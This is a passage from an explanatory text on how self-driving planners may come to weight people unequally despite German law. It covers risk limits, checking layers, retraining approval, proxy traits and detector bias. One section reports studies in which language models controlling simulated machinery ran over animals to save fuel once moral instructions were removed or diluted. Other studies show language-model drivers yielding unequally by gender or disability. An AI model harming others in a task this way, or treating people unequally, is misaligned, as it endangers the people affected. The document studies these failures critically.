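Because D is an average, a planner can satisfy the limit while exceeding it in some scenes. For example, a planner that overtakes closely in 20 scenes out of 100 and stays behind in the other 80 has an average expected harm of 0.0088. This is below a limit of 0.01, even though each close overtake exceeds it. Only a limit on every path would rule out those overtakes.

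However, a strict risk limit on every path cannot be used to choose a path when harm is unavoidable. In the earlier example of the pedestrian and the cyclist, the risks of 0.12 and 0.10 are both far above 0.01, so the limit rules out both manoeuvres. The car needs a fallback, such as taking the path with the lowest total risk, and any rule about weighting people has to be part of that fallback.

A limit on total harm also doesn't control who bears it. Engineers could add a second constraint, such as a cap on the difference in average risk between older and younger pedestrians. They would then need to know people's ages during training so that the finished car would ignore age. Using ages this way seems compatible with the purpose of the German ban, though the Road Traffic Act doesn't address it.

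Li and Okhrin tested constrained training with a cost based on the Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and the worst case. They trained planners on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's public recordings and tested them on 75 others. An "ethical" version of the cost counted everyone's risk, and a "selfish" version counted only the car's own. For comparison, they also trained planners that used the same costs as ordinary penalties, and one that used neither cost. The table gives average risk in the test scenes.

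| Planner | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish, penalty | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Ethical, penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Selfish, limit 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Ethical, limit 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Selfish, limit 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Ethical, limit 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Selfish, limit 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical, limit 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

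The penalty alone cut the risk to others by 60%, so penalties can be useful despite their weakness in principle. The ethical planner with the tightest limit cut that risk by 82%. A heavier penalty might have narrowed the difference, but Li and Okhrin report only one penalty setting.

The paper concludes that considering other people also makes the car safer. This holds at the two tighter limits, but at a limit of 1.0 the selfish planner had the lower risk to its own car. The paper also says that tightening the limit reduced risk in both versions, but the selfish planner's risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before it fell. Results varied a lot between scenes (the best figure, 0.071, has a standard deviation of 0.074), so small differences in the table mean little.

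In one scene, on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the planner without a risk cost overtook a cyclist with an uncomfortably small gap, while the ethical planner stayed behind. In another, a left turn across another car's path, the planner without a risk cost came within 0.4 seconds of a collision, while the ethical planner kept the risk low throughout.

Training the planner to stay within the limit was difficult. High-risk moments are so rare in recorded traffic that the measured risk is nearly always close to zero, and the planner learns little from it. Li and Okhrin therefore replayed the most informative moments more often. When they removed either this extra replay or the network's memory of the previous few moments, the planner failed to stay reliably within a limit of 1.0 during training. Including a limit in the training formula doesn't guarantee that the planner will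 stay within it.

The test also made driving much easier than it is on real roads by giving the planner perfect information about where everyone was. Its measure of risk to others combined pedestrians and cyclists with people in vehicles, so a planner could do well on it while giving pedestrians less than their share of the improvement.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar limit to risk predicted several steps ahead. In testing, when the predicted risk of an action is too high, the system adds random noise to the action. This may move the car away from a bad choice, but it doesn't give avoiding a person priority over avoiding a parked van.

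### A separate layer that checks the path

Engineers can also leave the network unchanged and use a second system to check the path it outputs. The second system either accepts the path or intervenes. Waymo's validation layer and the conventional safety system in the Mercedes both work this way.

This method fits the German rules best. Engineers can write the ranking of people above property into the checking layer, give everyone's risk the same weight, and show an inspector the code. When harm is unavoidable, the layer could sort the remaining paths much as the Munich planner does. If the layer can only accept or reject paths, it may reject them all and leave the car with no approved path, which is the same problem a strict limit has.

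Even a good layer only rejects paths that break its rules, and doesn't control how the network chooses among the rest. Suppose the layer requires at least 1.5 metres of clearance, and the network consistently passes one group of cyclists at 1.6 metres and another at 1.9. The layer accepts every pass, even though the first group always gets less room.

The layer must also detect people correctly before it can protect them. And it might not consist entirely of rules. Waymo's layer, for example, is AI-based and uses techniques including reinforcement learning. If a learned component ranks the paths, an inspector faces the original problem again.

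### Language models as drivers

Some researchers want language models to make the difficult decisions. *SACA* (2025) uses one for extreme collision risks, such as a truck running a red light at a junction, on the grounds that it can take law and ethics into account and explain its reasoning. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at spatial reasoning, so it uses them for slower reasoning about unusual scenes. Alpamayo-R1's response time suggests speed is becoming less of an obstacle.

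A developer can write a rule such as "ignore age and sex" into a language model's instructions, but *HarvestBench* (2026) gives good reason not to rely on this. It put nine language models in charge of simulated machinery and recorded 7,201 decisions, including whether to run over animals to save fuel. Every model consistently avoided rocks, so all of them could handle the controls and the costs. When the researchers removed the references to moral behaviour from the instructions, the models almost always ran over the animals. When they kept the moral instruction but added four points about how the machine drives, some kill rates rose by 15 to 35 percentage points.

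Those four points had nothing to do with animals. A real car's instructions would contain far more technical detail, and engineers would change it often. Killing an animal to save fuel would also go against the German ranking of animals above ordinary property. The results show that an unrelated edit can weaken a written rule, but they don't show how the same models would treat people.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) offers a way to measure whether instructions work. Researchers show a model a scene, such as a cyclist on a road where overtaking is forbidden, first without human reasons and then with reasons such as safety, legality and efficiency. They then check whether the reasons change the model's decision and bring it closer to what experts recommend.

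Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, could build a rule in more deeply. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used fine-tuning to make a "rational" and a "moral" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tested both versions and the original on dilemmas about self-driving cars. A developer could fine-tune a model on the German rules in the same way.

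Most dilemma tests are a poor guide to whether that would succeed. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the model must answer "A" or "B" to say whom the car should save. Like the original Moral Machine, this format has no option for treating both equally. A model that ignored age would still have to pick someone, so only a long series of answers could show that it had no preference.

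*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* uses a long series of scenarios. For each factor, such as age, it calculates how much the chance of being saved changes when only that factor changes. The same method could test whether a model complies with German law, but the target would be different, since a compliant model would score zero for both age and sex.

A model's answers to written dilemmas may also not predict what it does with camera images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found more demographic bias and weaker moral reasoning when models processed visual information, and concluded that safety training in text does not carry over to images. A driving model that treats people equally in written tests could therefore still treat them unequally on the road.

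The test closest to everyday driving concerns pedestrians who want to cross the road. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) found that language models acting as drivers can reproduce human drivers' biases. It also cites an earlier test in which neither of two popular methods worked well at reducing hallucinations that may lead to bias in models with vision. Drivers decide whether to yield much more often than they choose a victim, and people whom cars rarely yield to face more risk every time they cross.

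### Retraining and approval

Retraining can change how a planner treats people, even if it complied with the rules when it was licensed. Rule 18 of the German ethics code restricts self-learning systems. The Ethics Commission explained that engineers train a "learning" system during development, while a "self-learning" one also improves itself in operation, so cars that start out identical gradually become different. The Commission wanted to keep self-learning systems out of safety-critical functions until there was enough certainty that they judged situations correctly.

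A robotaxi fleet falls between these categories. Waymo retrains its planner on its cars' experience on the road, but releases a new version only after a safety review. If every car runs a fixed version, the Commission's worry about cars coming to behave differently from one another doesn't arise. It seems reasonable to treat such a fleet as a learning system, provided somebody checks each release against the other rules, including the ban on considering personal characteristics.

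In Germany, the federal motor transport authority must approve any change to a licensed driverless car before anyone uses it, under section 4(5) of the ordinance by the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr. The provision has no exception for software or for small changes. Reading "changes" to mean only hardware or written code would miss the changes that matter most, because retraining can alter every number in a network without changing a line of ordinary code. On the plain reading, a company that retrains its planner every month needs twelve approvals a year.

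Requiring approval for retrained networks can delay urgent fixes. Suppose a German robotaxi had the construction-zone fault that led to Waymo's recall. The company might have a corrected network within days, but it would need approval before installing it. Until then, it would have to keep the cars away from construction zones or off the road. A quick procedure for urgent fixes would help, but exempting retrained networks altogether would make the original licence largely meaningless.

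The authority has strong formal powers. A manufacturer applying for a licence must declare that its car weighs risks as section 1e requires. The authority must revoke the licence if the cars stop meeting section 1e(2), which includes the ban on weighting by personal characteristics. Revocation on this ground does not depend on intent, which supports the view that the ban covers weights nobody wrote, such as those a planner learns.

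The authority can also demand access to a car's software and algorithms. If the car used a written cost function, an official could look up the weights. The largest version of Alpamayo-R1 has seven billion parameters, and none of them is labelled as the weight for pedestrians. The authority would learn more by running the old and new versions through the same scenes and comparing whom each puts at risk. The ordinance lets it attach conditions to a licence at any time, so it could require this comparison for every release. Rule 18 recommends that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, which could supply the scenes.

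## How optimisation can produce unequal weights nobody wrote

An authority that compares two versions of a planner needs a way to measure how much weight each version gives to a person's risk. Reading the written weights, if there are any, is not enough, because engineers can assign everyone the same weight and still build a car that gives some people's risk less weight. This hidden reweighting can come from the training data, the objective or a mistake.

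### A formula for effective weight

Let J be the score a planner gives a path, where a higher score is worse, and let pᵢ be the probability that the path ends in a collision with person i. Raise pᵢ slightly, leave everything else alone and note how much J changes. Then do the same for person j. The effective weight of i against j is the ratio of the two changes:

Eᵢⱼ = (∂J / ∂pᵢ) / (∂J / ∂pⱼ)

A simple additive cost has the form J = w₁p₁H₁ + w₂p₂H₂ + …, where w is a person's written weight and H the harm expected from a collision with them. The ratio then becomes:

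Eᵢⱼ = (wᵢ × Hᵢ) / (wⱼ × Hⱼ)

In the earlier pedestrian and cyclist example, the harms were 0.2 and 0.5. If both people have a written weight of 1, the cyclist's effective weight against the pedestrian is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. This is not unfair, because hitting the cyclist would do more harm. The ratio should equal one only if both collisions would do the same harm, for example if two people stood in the same spot in turn. In other cases, an analyst can divide E by Hᵢ / Hⱼ to get the weight per unit of risk.

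Even then, equal written weights don't guarantee a ratio of one. In the worked example for the Munich planner, path A put the pedestrian at a risk of 0.12 and the occupant at 0.01, and it scored 0.575 with equal weights on total risk, equality and the worst case. If the occupant were five times as likely to be hurt, at 50% instead of 10%, the occupant's risk would rise to 0.05, but the score would improve to 0.555. This is because the equality term that Geisslinger and colleagues included improves the score when the gap in risk between the two people is smaller. The occupant's effective weight is therefore negative. With the weights from Geisslinger's later survey, it is positive but only 0.38 of the pedestrian's per unit of risk.

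The occupant counts for less here because they are safer, not because of who they are. The term will often protect people outside the car, but an engineer who set three weights equal would probably not expect the planner to treat extra danger to someone as an improvement.

At least six features of ordinary optimisation can make effective weights unequal. Nobody seems to have measured any of them in a commercial robotaxi's planner.

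| Source of the unequal weight | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Copying human drivers | Measured in drivers and in general-purpose language models; inferred for planners |
| Minimising expected payouts | Inferred; measured in a hospital algorithm with a similar objective |
| Discounting people who break traffic rules | Inferred from a published formula |
| Averaging risk over a crowd | Inferred from published formulas |
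| Rewarding comfort and progress | Simulated in research planners; the effect on passengers' weight is inferred |
| Proxies for a forbidden trait | Measured in hiring and medicine; inferred for planners |

### Copying human drivers

Suppose recorded drivers brake for a younger pedestrian once the chance of hitting her reaches 1%, but for an older pedestrian only at 1.4%. If both collisions would be equally harmful, a network that copies these drivers effectively gives the older pedestrian 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71, of the younger one's weight. These thresholds are invented, but real drivers do stop more readily for some people than for others.

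In *Using Infrastructure to Boost Safety in a PNT World* (positioning, navigation and timing), Haddad and Bhat (2025) analysed more than 1,000 hours of video from two junctions in Austin, Texas. Drivers failed to yield in 13.3% of 2,767 encounters with pedestrians. The rate was 11.5% for young adults and 23.2% for people who looked older than 40. After allowing for other factors, the researchers estimate that drivers were 85% more likely to fail to yield to the older group. Drivers were also 22% more likely to fail to yield to men than to women, and to Black or Brown pedestrians than to white ones.

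The result for age calls for caution because most of the earlier studies that Haddad and Bhat review found no effect of age, and one found that drivers yielded more to older people. Haddad and Bhat suggest that drivers lose patience because older people cross more slowly. If so, the drivers were reacting to walking speed rather than age, but a network that copied them would still treat older people worse.

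The evidence on race includes a controlled experiment in Portland, Oregon, in which three Black men and three white men of similar height and build, identically dressed, took turns waiting at a marked crossing. *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2014) reports that, on average, 2.02 cars passed the Black men before one stopped, against 0.98 for the white men, and that the Black men waited 9.8 seconds and the white men 7.4. With three men in each group, individual differences could explain part of this gap. The share of first cars that stopped also did not differ significantly between the groups. The gap may be smaller elsewhere. In a Milwaukee study reported by Streetsblog (2018), drivers were only 2 percent more likely to yield to white pedestrians.

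The men in Portland stayed on the kerb, where Oregon law did not yet require drivers to stop for them, so Goddard and colleagues were measuring drivers' courtesy. A company that discards recordings of illegal or unsafe driving, as NVIDIA does, would probably keep a recording of a driver who lawfully passed a waiting pedestrian. Unequal courtesy would therefore remain in its training data.

In a poster titled *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, the Austin researchers Beliveau, Haddad and colleagues warn that training on biased data could build existing disparities into AI systems. The closest test of this is *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, in which researchers asked language models whether a car should stop. They took 3,157 written descriptions of real street scenes and added only a detail about the pedestrian.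 Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender, in 61% when it described the pedestrian as female, and in only 10% when it described the pedestrian as paralysed. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and the gaps between groups were tiny.

The title suggests that the models inherit drivers' biases, but the results only partly support this. Most studies find that human drivers yield more to women, whereas Qwen-3 yielded to them least. Among the image-based models, Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it classed as fair-skinned and none of those it classed as dark-skinned. SPHINX showed roughly the opposite pattern, stopping for 20% of the people it classed as Black and 10% of those it classed as white. The image results are weaker evidence because the scenes differed in more than the pedestrian. These models treat people unequally, but a developer could not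 predict the direction from studies of human drivers.

### Minimising expected payouts

A company might reasonably set its planner to minimise the expected cost of claims. If one person's death would cost the insurer €900,000 and another's €300,000, the planner then gives the first person three times the effective weight. It would steer towards the second person even if that path was 2.9 times as likely to cause a death. Because damages depend on lost income and dependants, the weights would too, although neither appears in the code. With the invented German claims from the chapter on insurance, a working parent's death would count about 19 times as much as a child's.

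No carmaker is known to train a planner this way. It is easier to imagine a milder form of optimisation, in which a company tests several versions of its planner and releases the one with the lowest forecast claims. If two versions injured the same number of people, the company would release the one that injured people with lower incomes.

Software trained to predict costs can give people unequal weight even when nobody programs it to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines software used in American hospitals to select patients for extra care. Its developers left out race and trained it to predict future medical costs. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software rated the Black patients as needing less help. The researchers calculated that correcting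 this would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Discounting people who break traffic rules

The Munich planner's responsibility term discounts the risk to rule-breakers. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted it partly as a deterrent, because pedestrians who know that a self-driving car will stop might step in front of it whenever they like. The term could deter an impatient commuter, but not a five-year-old who runs after a ball without thinking about what the car will do.

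Unavoidable-harm decisions often begin when someone appears where the car did not expect them, so many of the people involved may have broken a rule. If 80% of the children and 40% of the adults in these decisions had done so, a 30% discount for rule-breaking would give the average child a weight of 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76 and the average adult a weight of 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. A child's effective weight would then be about 0.86 of an adult's, although the planner has no information about age.

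The percentages are made up, and the evidence for the assumption behind them is modest. Haddad and Bhat cite a Utah study in which children and adolescents were more likely to cross against the signal, but their own sample contained only 39 minors. They also cite a Canadian study in which older adults more often set off on green and were still crossing on red, probably because they walked slowly. A discount based on the colour of the light would therefore also count against older adults. In Austin, men, Black pedestrians and people with visible signs of homelessness all broke crossing rules more often.

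To exempt children from the discount, the planner would have to estimate who is a child, and it would give a child who runs into the road more weight than an adult who does the same. Age would again be a reason for unequal weights. Dropping the discount for everyone avoids this problem but treats a reckless adult like a careful one.

Drivers in Austin failed to yield in 34.8% of their encounters with pedestrians who were crossing unlawfully, compared with 12.4% for those crossing lawfully. A planner trained on recordings like these could learn to give less weight to people who cross unlawfully, even if its formula has no responsibility term.

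### Averaging risk over a crowd

Geisslinger and colleagues divided total risk by the number of road users so that the score would stay on the same scale in busy and quiet scenes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* also divides its risk costs by the number of other road users. This causes a problem because other terms in the formula don't shrink in the same way.

In the invented example below, only one pedestrian is in danger. The planner adds average risk to the worst-case term, which has a tenth of the weight.

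| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's probability × harm | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Worst-case term after weighting | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Score with 2 people detected | 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 | 0.04 + 0.08 = **0.12** |
| Score with 20 people detected | 0.01 + 0.04 = **0.05** | 0.004 + 0.08 = 0.084 |

With two people in view, the car takes path B. If eighteen more people are standing nearby, in no danger on either path, it takes path A, which makes the pedestrian's risk two and a half times as high.

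Averaging gives everyone within a scene equal weight, but the same person counts for less against the fixed terms in a busy street than in an empty one. If crowded districts are poorer or younger than quiet ones, poorer or younger people will count for less on average.

In busy scenes, averaging also worsened the flaw in the original responsibility term, which Geisslinger's dissertation corrects. In a group of five, the total-risk term counts 0.2 of each person's risk, so a discount of 0.3 that is not divided by five leaves a child who has run into the road with a weight of −0.1. It would also be sensible to count only people whom at least one available path endangers, which would remove the eighteen bystanders from the example.

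### Rewarding comfort and progress

A comfort term can give passengers' safety extra weight without referring to safety, because the manoeuvres that make passengers uncomfortable also tend to endanger them. Suppose a shuttle has one standing passenger, and braking hard would cut a pedestrian's risk by 0.008 but add 0.005 to the passenger's, because the passenger might fall. A planner that counted both people's risk equally would brake hard. If the cost function also adds a penalty of 0.005 for abrupt braking, the total penalty for braking hard is 0.010, which exceeds the 0.008 reduction in the pedestrian's risk, so the shuttle brakes gently.

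Every written weight on risk in this example is 1, but the shuttle behaves as if the passenger's weight were 2, because the formula counts the passenger's risk once as risk and again as discomfort. An inspector who raised only the passenger's collision probability in the formula would miss this, because the discomfort term depends on the braking, not the probability. The inspector would have to watch which manoeuvre the shuttle chose. If both people's lives were in danger, a doubled weight for passengers would also conflict with the German rule that people outside the car may not rank below its occupants.

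Rewarding progress has a similar effect, because passengers arrive sooner while people outside the car bear part of the added risk. The simulated Munich car made such a trade when it overtook the scooter without a risk limit.

Geisslinger and colleagues exclude comfort and progress from the final choice when no valid path is left, but still count them in the seconds before, when the car's speed helps determine whether harm becomes unavoidable. A network rewarded for progress throughout its training may have no mechanism for excluding progress once no valid path is left.

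### Proxies for age and income

A planner that never receives anyone's age may still receive their height, gait, clothing and location. Suppose it learns to give people who walk slower than one metre per second a weight of 0.8, perhaps because the drivers in its training data often passed in front of them. If 60% of people over 80 walk that slowly and 5% of people in their thirties do, the average weights are 0.88 and 0.99, so the older group's effective weight is 0.89 of the younger group's. An eighty-five-year-old who walks briskly would keep her full weight, but the planner would also disadvantage people of any age who walk slowly because of a disability.

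Research on other systems has repeatedly found that a trait still influences the results after it is removed from the inputs. The hospital algorithm had no input for race. Reuters (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described software that learned from ten years of job applications and marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon's engineers made it neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate through others.

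Signs of traits such as race are even harder to remove from images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which doctors cannot do by eye. The networks could still do this after the researchers badly degraded the images. Blurring the pedestrians in a car's camera feed may therefore hide less than an engineer would expect.

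The yielding benchmark offers a smaller example. A vision model drafted its descriptions of street scenes and, without being asked, mentioned the pedestrian's gender 258 times in 3,346 descriptions. The researchers removed these words by hand. The models they tested stopped more often, on average, when a description contained no demographic details. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* concludes that filtering out such details is promising, and it probably is when the trait appears as a word that someone can delete.

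Walking speed is different, because the car needs it to predict when a pedestrian will be out of the way. A person who walks at 1.4 metres per second crosses a 3.5-metre lane in 2.5 seconds, and a person who walks at half that speed takes 5. A planner that ignored the difference would predict that slow walkers clear the lane sooner than they do, and would hit more of them. Speed should affect the estimated probability of a collision, but not how much a collision matters. Engineers can separate these two uses in a written cost function, but a learned planner may combine them in the same parameters.

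Appearance and place can stand in for income. Austin drivers failed to yield in 39.7% of encounters with pedestrians who showed signs of homelessness, though that is only about 23 of 58 encounters. In Las Vegas, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (2017) compared one crossing in a richer neighbourhood with one in a poorer neighbourhood. The first car in the nearest lane yielded 51.5% of the time at the richer crossing and 70.7% at the poorer one. With only one crossing of each kind, road layout could explain the whole difference. A network that learned from these drivers would still associate each place with how drivers behaved there, which in this case would favour pedestrians in the poorer area. However, when the pedestrian was already in the road at the richer crossing, more cars drove past the Black woman in the study than past the white woman.

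### Intent or effect

When lives are unavoidably at stake, Germany's Road Traffic Act forbids a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics. If the ban covers only what engineers intended, all six kinds of reweighting are probably lawful, because engineers may have chosen the payout objective or the discount deliberately, but not in order to weight anyone by age or sex.

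The wording gives each side some support. In the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, letter a requires a system that "ausgelegt ist" (is designed) to avoid and reduce harm, while letter c uses "vorsieht" (provides for). Parliament could have repeated "ausgelegt ist" if it had wanted letter c to cover only design choices, or written "bewirkt" (brings about) if it had wanted to cover every effect. The Bundesregierung's bill already used "ausgelegt ist" and "vorsieht", so no later amendment explains the choice.

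A stronger objection to the intent reading is that it rewards companies for not testing their planners. A manufacturer that found an effective weight of 0.71 for older pedestrians and released the planner anyway could hardly deny that its system provided for the difference, but it would be safe if it had never run the test. That is hard to reconcile with the manufacturer's duty to declare that the car complies, which a company could hardly do honestly for a learned planner it hadn't checked.

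A reading that looks only at effects would prohibit too much. A planner that takes extra care around everyone on foot will especially benefit children and very old people, who are less likely to be driving, but few people would call that forbidden weighting by age. Almost any useful rule will affect some groups more than others, so a court that adopted this reading would need a way to separate acceptable differences from unacceptable ones.

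Under EU equality directives, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination, even if nobody proves a motive, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had kept most part-time workers out of its pension scheme, and far more women than men worked part time. The European Court of Justice held that this broke the rule on equal pay unless the store could show objective reasons unrelated to sex. In *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity company in Bulgaria had hung its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court held that this could be indirect discrimination even without an ethnic motive, which suggests how a judge might treat planning software that makes a car drive differently in different neighbourhoods.

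The test gives fairly sensible results when applied to a planner. Using walking speed to predict where someone will be is necessary. Minimising payouts is unnecessary, because a company can minimise injuries instead. Counting bystanders whom no path endangers is also unnecessary. A gap that a network copied from impatient drivers serves no aim. The discount for rule-breakers is the most debatable, since discouraging people from stepping in front of cars is a legitimate aim, but nobody has shown that the discount would achieve it.

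The analogy has limits. Letter c contains no exception for justified weighting, and the phrase "anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (on the basis of personal characteristics) better describes a weight based on the trait itself than one that merely correlates with it. Germany's general equal-treatment statute mainly covers employment and certain contracts, and a pedestrian has no contract with the operator of the robotaxi that endangers her. A court could reasonably apply letter c to a stable weight that follows age or a stand-in such as an elderly appearance, whatever the engineers intended. Extending letter c to every unequal outcome would probably require new legislation.

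Even the broadest reading of letter c would not cover most of the encounters in Austin and Portland, because they involved no unavoidable danger to life. A robotaxi that learned from drivers like those could make older people wait longer at every crossing without violating letter c.

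## Unequal detection and unequal vulnerability to injury

A planner can only weigh the risk to people whom the car's perception software has detected. If the software misses a child, the planner gives her no weight, whatever weights the engineers wrote. If it detects her, the planner still has to estimate how badly a collision would hurt her, and the same impact is more likely to kill some people than others. Engineers can try to fix unequal detection by building better detectors, but unequal vulnerability is harder to fix because people disagree about what equal treatment would mean.

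### What a missed person counts for

Suppose a hypothetical car detects 95% of the adults it encounters and 80% of the children. If a detected person has a weight of 1 and a missed person a weight of 0, the average child has 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%, of the average adult's weight, even though the planner has no information about age.

The calculation assumes that the planner treats all detected people alike, ignores undetected people, and receives each detection either in time or not at all. The average also obscures the difference between the four in five children who get full weight and the one in five who gets none.

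The figure of 0.84 understates the problem when a car has to hit either a child or an adult. Suppose that the two paths are otherwise equally dangerous and that missing one person doesn't make the car more likely to miss the other:

| Whom the car detects | Share of cases | Whom it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | Either, equally often |
| Only the adult | 19% | The child |
| Only the child | 4% | The adult |
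| Neither | 1% | Either, equally often |

The car hits the child in 57.5% of cases and the adult in 42.5%, so it hits children about 1.35 times as often as adults. In most of the cases that account for the difference, the car steers towards what looks like an empty path.

### Skin tone, age and sex

Early research concentrated on skin tone. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested eight detection models on BDD100K, a public collection of American driving images. They used a scale from dermatology to compare how well the models detected people with lighter and darker skin. They measured this by average precision, which rises when a detector finds more people and raises fewer false alarms.

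A detector marks each person with a box, and the researchers compared that box with one drawn by hand. When they required the two boxes to overlap by 75%, the models scored 67.1% on average for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. With a required overlap of 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%. The models therefore seem to have found both groups about equally well but located darker-skinned people less precisely. That is less serious than missing them, but it could still give the car's planning software the wrong position for a person.

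The test images contained only 100 darker-skinned people large enough to label. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the score for this group could be off by as much as 17 percentage points, more than the gap they found. However, the gap at the stricter standard appeared in all eight models and remained when they excluded partly hidden people. Their university, Georgia Tech, acknowledged that they could not test the car industry's own models or training data because these are not public.

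*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test of eight detectors on four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 38.6% of darker-skinned people and 31.1% of lighter-skinned people. Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, account for nearly all of this difference, and the average gap across the other six is about a quarter of a percentage point. A later version of the study, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports only a small gap. Such studies also have trouble separating skin tone from other features of a scene, such as crowds and obstructions. *ICON²* (2023) tries to address this problem.

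The evidence on age is much stronger. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on photographs of 589 people, mostly in urban settings. The 24 most accurate methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. Only about 41 of the people were children, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 591 children and 19,524 adults. All eight detectors they tested missed a larger share of children than of adults, on average 46.6% compared with 26.9%. The later version of their paper gives 43.9% and 23.8%.

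Faster R-CNN missed fewer people than the other detectors, but it still missed 28.3% of children and 6.9% of adults. By the calculation above, a child would count for about 0.77 of an adult, which is worse than in the invented example.

Children are harder to detect partly because they take up less of the image. Brandão adds that they run, sit and bend down more than adults do, and that training data contain few of them.

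Differences between men and women were small by day but larger at night:

| Average share missed | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 20.2% | 36.6% |
| Women | 20.0% | 40.1% |
| Adults | 21.7% | 41.9% |
| Children | 43.8% | 68.5% |

In the first version of the study by Li and colleagues, all eight detectors missed more women than men at night, and the difference was statistically significant for six.

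A company should not choose a detector only because it treats groups equally. The most accurate detector in Brandão's comparison missed children almost twice as often as adults, yet it found more children than the next-best one, so rejecting it as unfair would have made children less safe. Patrick Lin makes a similar point about crashes in the 2015 collection *Autonomes Fahren*, where he considers a car that does not swerve and therefore hits both potential victims. This treats them equally but seems much worse than hitting one.

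Better training can sometimes help both groups. When Wilson and colleagues tripled the weight given to errors on darker-skinned people during training, one model's score at the stricter standard rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for that group and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people.

### Newer detectors and other sensors

The detectors in these tests are old, and the systems in ordinary cars have improved a lot since 2019. *Pedestrian detection technologies show improvement at nighttime* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, describes tests in which a robotic adult dummy crossed in front of cars travelling at 25 mph. At night, automatic emergency braking avoided none of the collisions in 2019 and 60% of them in 2025. The tests didn't include a child dummy, so they don't show whether the cars improved as much at detecting children.

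There is still little research on how detection varies between people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found very few studies of bias in object detectors for cars. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest newer tests, examined posture rather than age or sex. It tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, a recent general-purpose detector, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who had their legs together or their arms straight, and people seen from the side, as people crossing the road usually are.

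Hiding a person's legs also reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. This could matter for children, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide most of a small child, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test that.

In the study, the share of pedestrians missed depended heavily on a setting that engineers choose. A detector gives each possible person a confidence score, and the software discards those below a threshold. The detector ALFNet missed 7.2% of pedestrians with no threshold and 60.6% with a threshold of 0.75. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight detectors, the figures were 1.2% and 10.8%. But a low threshold also makes a car brake more often for people who aren't there. A planner could instead keep doubtful detections and multiply the risk by the confidence, so that a child detected with 60% confidence would count for 0.6 instead of nothing.

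Lidar provides its own light, so darkness and skin tone should affect it less than they affect a camera. Size probably still matters, because if a child has half an adult's visible surface, about half as many laser points will land on her at the same distance. Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform*, report that pedestrians and cyclists are among the rarest and most poorly labelled classes in the training data. When they moved detectors trained on data from cars' sensors to a bicycle, the detectors still found cars reasonably well but had much more trouble with pedestrians and cyclists. They did not compare people by age, and nobody seems to have published detection rates by age or sex for a self-driving car that combines cameras, lidar and radar.

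In 2023, The Intercept obtained internal documents from the robotaxi company Cruise. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, they included a safety assessment that warned, "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children." The company had little data on children and relied partly on remote workers to identify them. Cruise replied that its software had detected children and only failed to classify them as children.

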